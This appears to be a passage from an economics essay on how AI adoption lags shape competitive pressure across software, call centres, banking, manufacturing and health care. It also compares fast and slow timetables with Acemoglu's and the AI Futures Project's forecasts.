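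Software rewrites suit AI unusually well, because the old program shows at every point what the new one should do. They bring customers little beyond speed and fewer crashes, but they may have a larger effect on competition between old and new firms. Young software companies used to have the advantage of having no old code, but if an established rival can replace its own in a few months, it can respond to them much sooner.

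Review and sales still slow the software industry, as they did the GitHub developers. A business customer with years of records in one company's product also needs a strong reason to switch.

Call centres mainly sell labour to other businesses, so they compete fiercely on price, and an AI system can take over whole calls. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a decline of about 2% a year. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, with the steepest drop in the latest. One large operator, TP, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of another, TaskUs, says AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%.

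The Philippines, a centre of the industry, complicates this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing firms employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and are still growing, though that count includes office work other than answering calls. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also finds that overseas call centre employment is rising.

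Low wages could explain much of the difference. If a call costs $5 to answer in Ohio, $2 in Manila and $3 with AI, an American company that wants to save money moves the work to Manila, and the Filipino operator loses no work to AI until AI costs less than $2 a call. That may not take long. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year, although the model is only part of the cost of a call. Contracts add to the delay, since a client with two years left on its contract cannot easily switch.

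### Banking, manufacturing and medicine

Banks were early to use AI but have been slow to make major changes with it. In Ramp's data, finance and insurance come close behind the information sector, and among the largest financial firms the share using AI is 50% or more. But Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that banks are holding off on major changes because they fear hacks, or having to pay when an agent buys something a customer did not want. Bank customers tend to be loyal, and a newcomer needs a licence before it can take deposits, so a bank that waits loses little. Old computer systems have also slowed banks down. Cheap software rewrites could help, but a bank that replaces its payment software still has to convince its regulator that the new version works.

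Manufacturers wait a long time after adopting AI for it to raise productivity. The sector ranks in the lower half for AI use, behind information, professional services, education and finance, according to Census data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Factories that used AI lost productivity at first, and older plants lost the most. New competitors can't increase the pressure as quickly as they do in software, because they have to build plants first. A parts maker may also keep its order for as long as the customer makes the product. But the buyer compares prices closely when the order comes up for renewal, so a manufacturer could face no pressure for years and then suddenly lose a large customer.

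Health care looks like a fast adopter. In the survey ending on 4 October, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all employers, though the sector's lead over the rest of the economy is narrowing. Doctors' offices and other outpatient services used it at about twice the rate of nursing homes. Much of this use is probably paperwork. Bick and colleagues found the least use in work that is manual or involves dealing directly with people, and they suggest that responsibility or liability may limit AI where the work involves care or safety.

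Hospitals that don't use AI also have little to fear from those that do. Insurers or governments pay most of the bill, patients often go wherever is nearest, and regulators have to approve many of the tools. One hospital's gains from AI may in practice never draw patients away from another, which suggests that competition is a weak reason for a hospital to skip testing its AI tools. Private scanning clinics that compete for referrals face more pressure.

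### A fast and a slow timetable

The four lags can be added up. The fast column below roughly describes a software market with young competitors, and the slow column an old industry with loyal customers. The numbers are assumptions, and the last column gives the reason for each.

| Lag | Fast | Slow | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| From availability to adoption | 2 months | 3 years | Microsoft's engineers took up new agents within weeks, but four years after ChatGPT's release three quarters of American employers do not use AI |
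| From adoption to gain | 3 months | 3 years | Microsoft's gains appeared in the first months, while one reading of the data on listed companies is that gains took about three years |
| From gain to rivals' lost sales | 6 months | 1 year | With yearly contracts that renew evenly, half of the customers can leave in six months, and the full trend shows after a year |
| From lost sales to rivals' response | 3 months | 2 years | A firm can buy a finished product and test it for three months, or go through a two-year dip of its own |
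| Total | 14 months | 9 years | |

If we count from January 2026, when companies began to roll out the current kind of agent, rivals on the fast timetable would be losing sales by December 2026 and would have responded by March 2027. On the slow timetable, they would respond at the start of 2035.

Three months of testing takes up about a fifth of the fast timetable and less than 3% of the slow one. If a rival acts on a forecast, the two middle lags disappear, leaving five months on the fast timetable and five years on the slow one. Testing then takes up 60% of the fast timetable, so a manager would be most tempted to cut it there.

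How soon a company comes under pressure also depends on how much its competitors gain. In the earlier example, a payroll company with AI-using competitors skipped its three-month test if the system would raise its productivity by more than 3.1%. A company that has stayed out of AI falls behind as similar companies gain from it. If they gain 0.8% a year from the start of 2025, the gap reaches 3.1% near the end of 2028. That rate is the highest that American finance chiefs' answers on revenue and jobs imply for 2025. If they instead gain 1.4% over three years from early 2026, as the executives forecast, and continue at that rate, the gap reaches 3.1% in autumn 2032. If the finance chiefs' own impression is right, with gains of 1.8% in 2025 and 3.0% in 2026, the gap passed 3.1% around June 2026.

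That applies only to a company that has to catch up all at once. A company that adds a system every year has only that year's gain at stake in each test, and even a 3.0% gain is slightly too small to make it skip a test. So the firms that waited longest are the most likely to rush, unless they can buy a product that other customers have already tested.

### Acemoglu and the AI Futures Project

Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% in total over a decade. He expected firms to find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of the economy's tasks in that time, and to save about 14% of the cost of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 0.7%, which he lowered to about 0.55% because some of the tasks would be harder for AI than the ones in the early experiments.

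In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimated acceleration of research inside one AI developer.

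One forecast is about what firms will gain and the other is about what AI will be able to do, so for a few years both could be right. The disagreement now is about how fast firms will use AI. Acemoglu said in October 2026 that agents had come early but firms were slow to use them. Better agents raise both of his numbers, the share of tasks and the saving on each, but only once firms use them. Other estimates are already far above his. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, which a technology company commissioned, estimates that using AI to its potential could add 0.5–0.7 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's yearly rate. It also reports that fewer than half of organisations have got beyond pilot projects.

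Competition could be intense in some markets even if the national average productivity gain were low. If 5% of firms gained 11% and the rest gained nothing, the average would be only 0.55%, but the competitors of those few firms would be under heavy pressure.

If the AI Futures Project's forecast comes true, some lags would shrink much more than others. AI that outperforms experts could redesign a firm's procedures and rewrite its old software, so the wait between adoption and gain might fall to weeks. It could also let a handful of people start an insurer that needs almost no claims staff, so the old insurers' slow adoption would matter less. But the new insurer would still need a licence, and its rivals' customers would still have policies that run until renewal. Most of the fast timetable's 14 months might remain, because customers take six of them to leave.

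### Signs of the fast timetable

The number of firms using AI is a poor warning sign of competitive pressure, since it can keep rising while use stays shallow. Better signs are the share of British firms using AI that use it extensively, now 10%, and the share of American firms using AI that use it in more than three business functions, now 43%. If either share doubled within a year, many more firms would have a competitor with lower costs.

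Prices should change next. The euro area firms that use AI most intensively expect to raise their prices by more than non-users do. If a survey found these firms planning price cuts instead, that would be strong evidence that savings had begun to reach customers. In call centres, the main sign to watch for is the decline reaching the Philippines, where AI has to cost less than low-wage workers.

The fast timetable can be tested earliest in software. If it is right, software companies that adopted agents in early 2026 should show clearly faster revenue growth than similar companies that did not. Accounts for 2026 will start to appear in the spring. Rice and Guerrini found no such lead among listed adopters up to 2025. If software companies show none either, the fast timetable is wrong for the industry that fits it best. Even if they do show a lead, we still won't know whether companies that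 fall behind will cut back on testing. That would require survey data on how long firms tested their latest AI system and why they stopped, which none of the large official surveys seems to collect.
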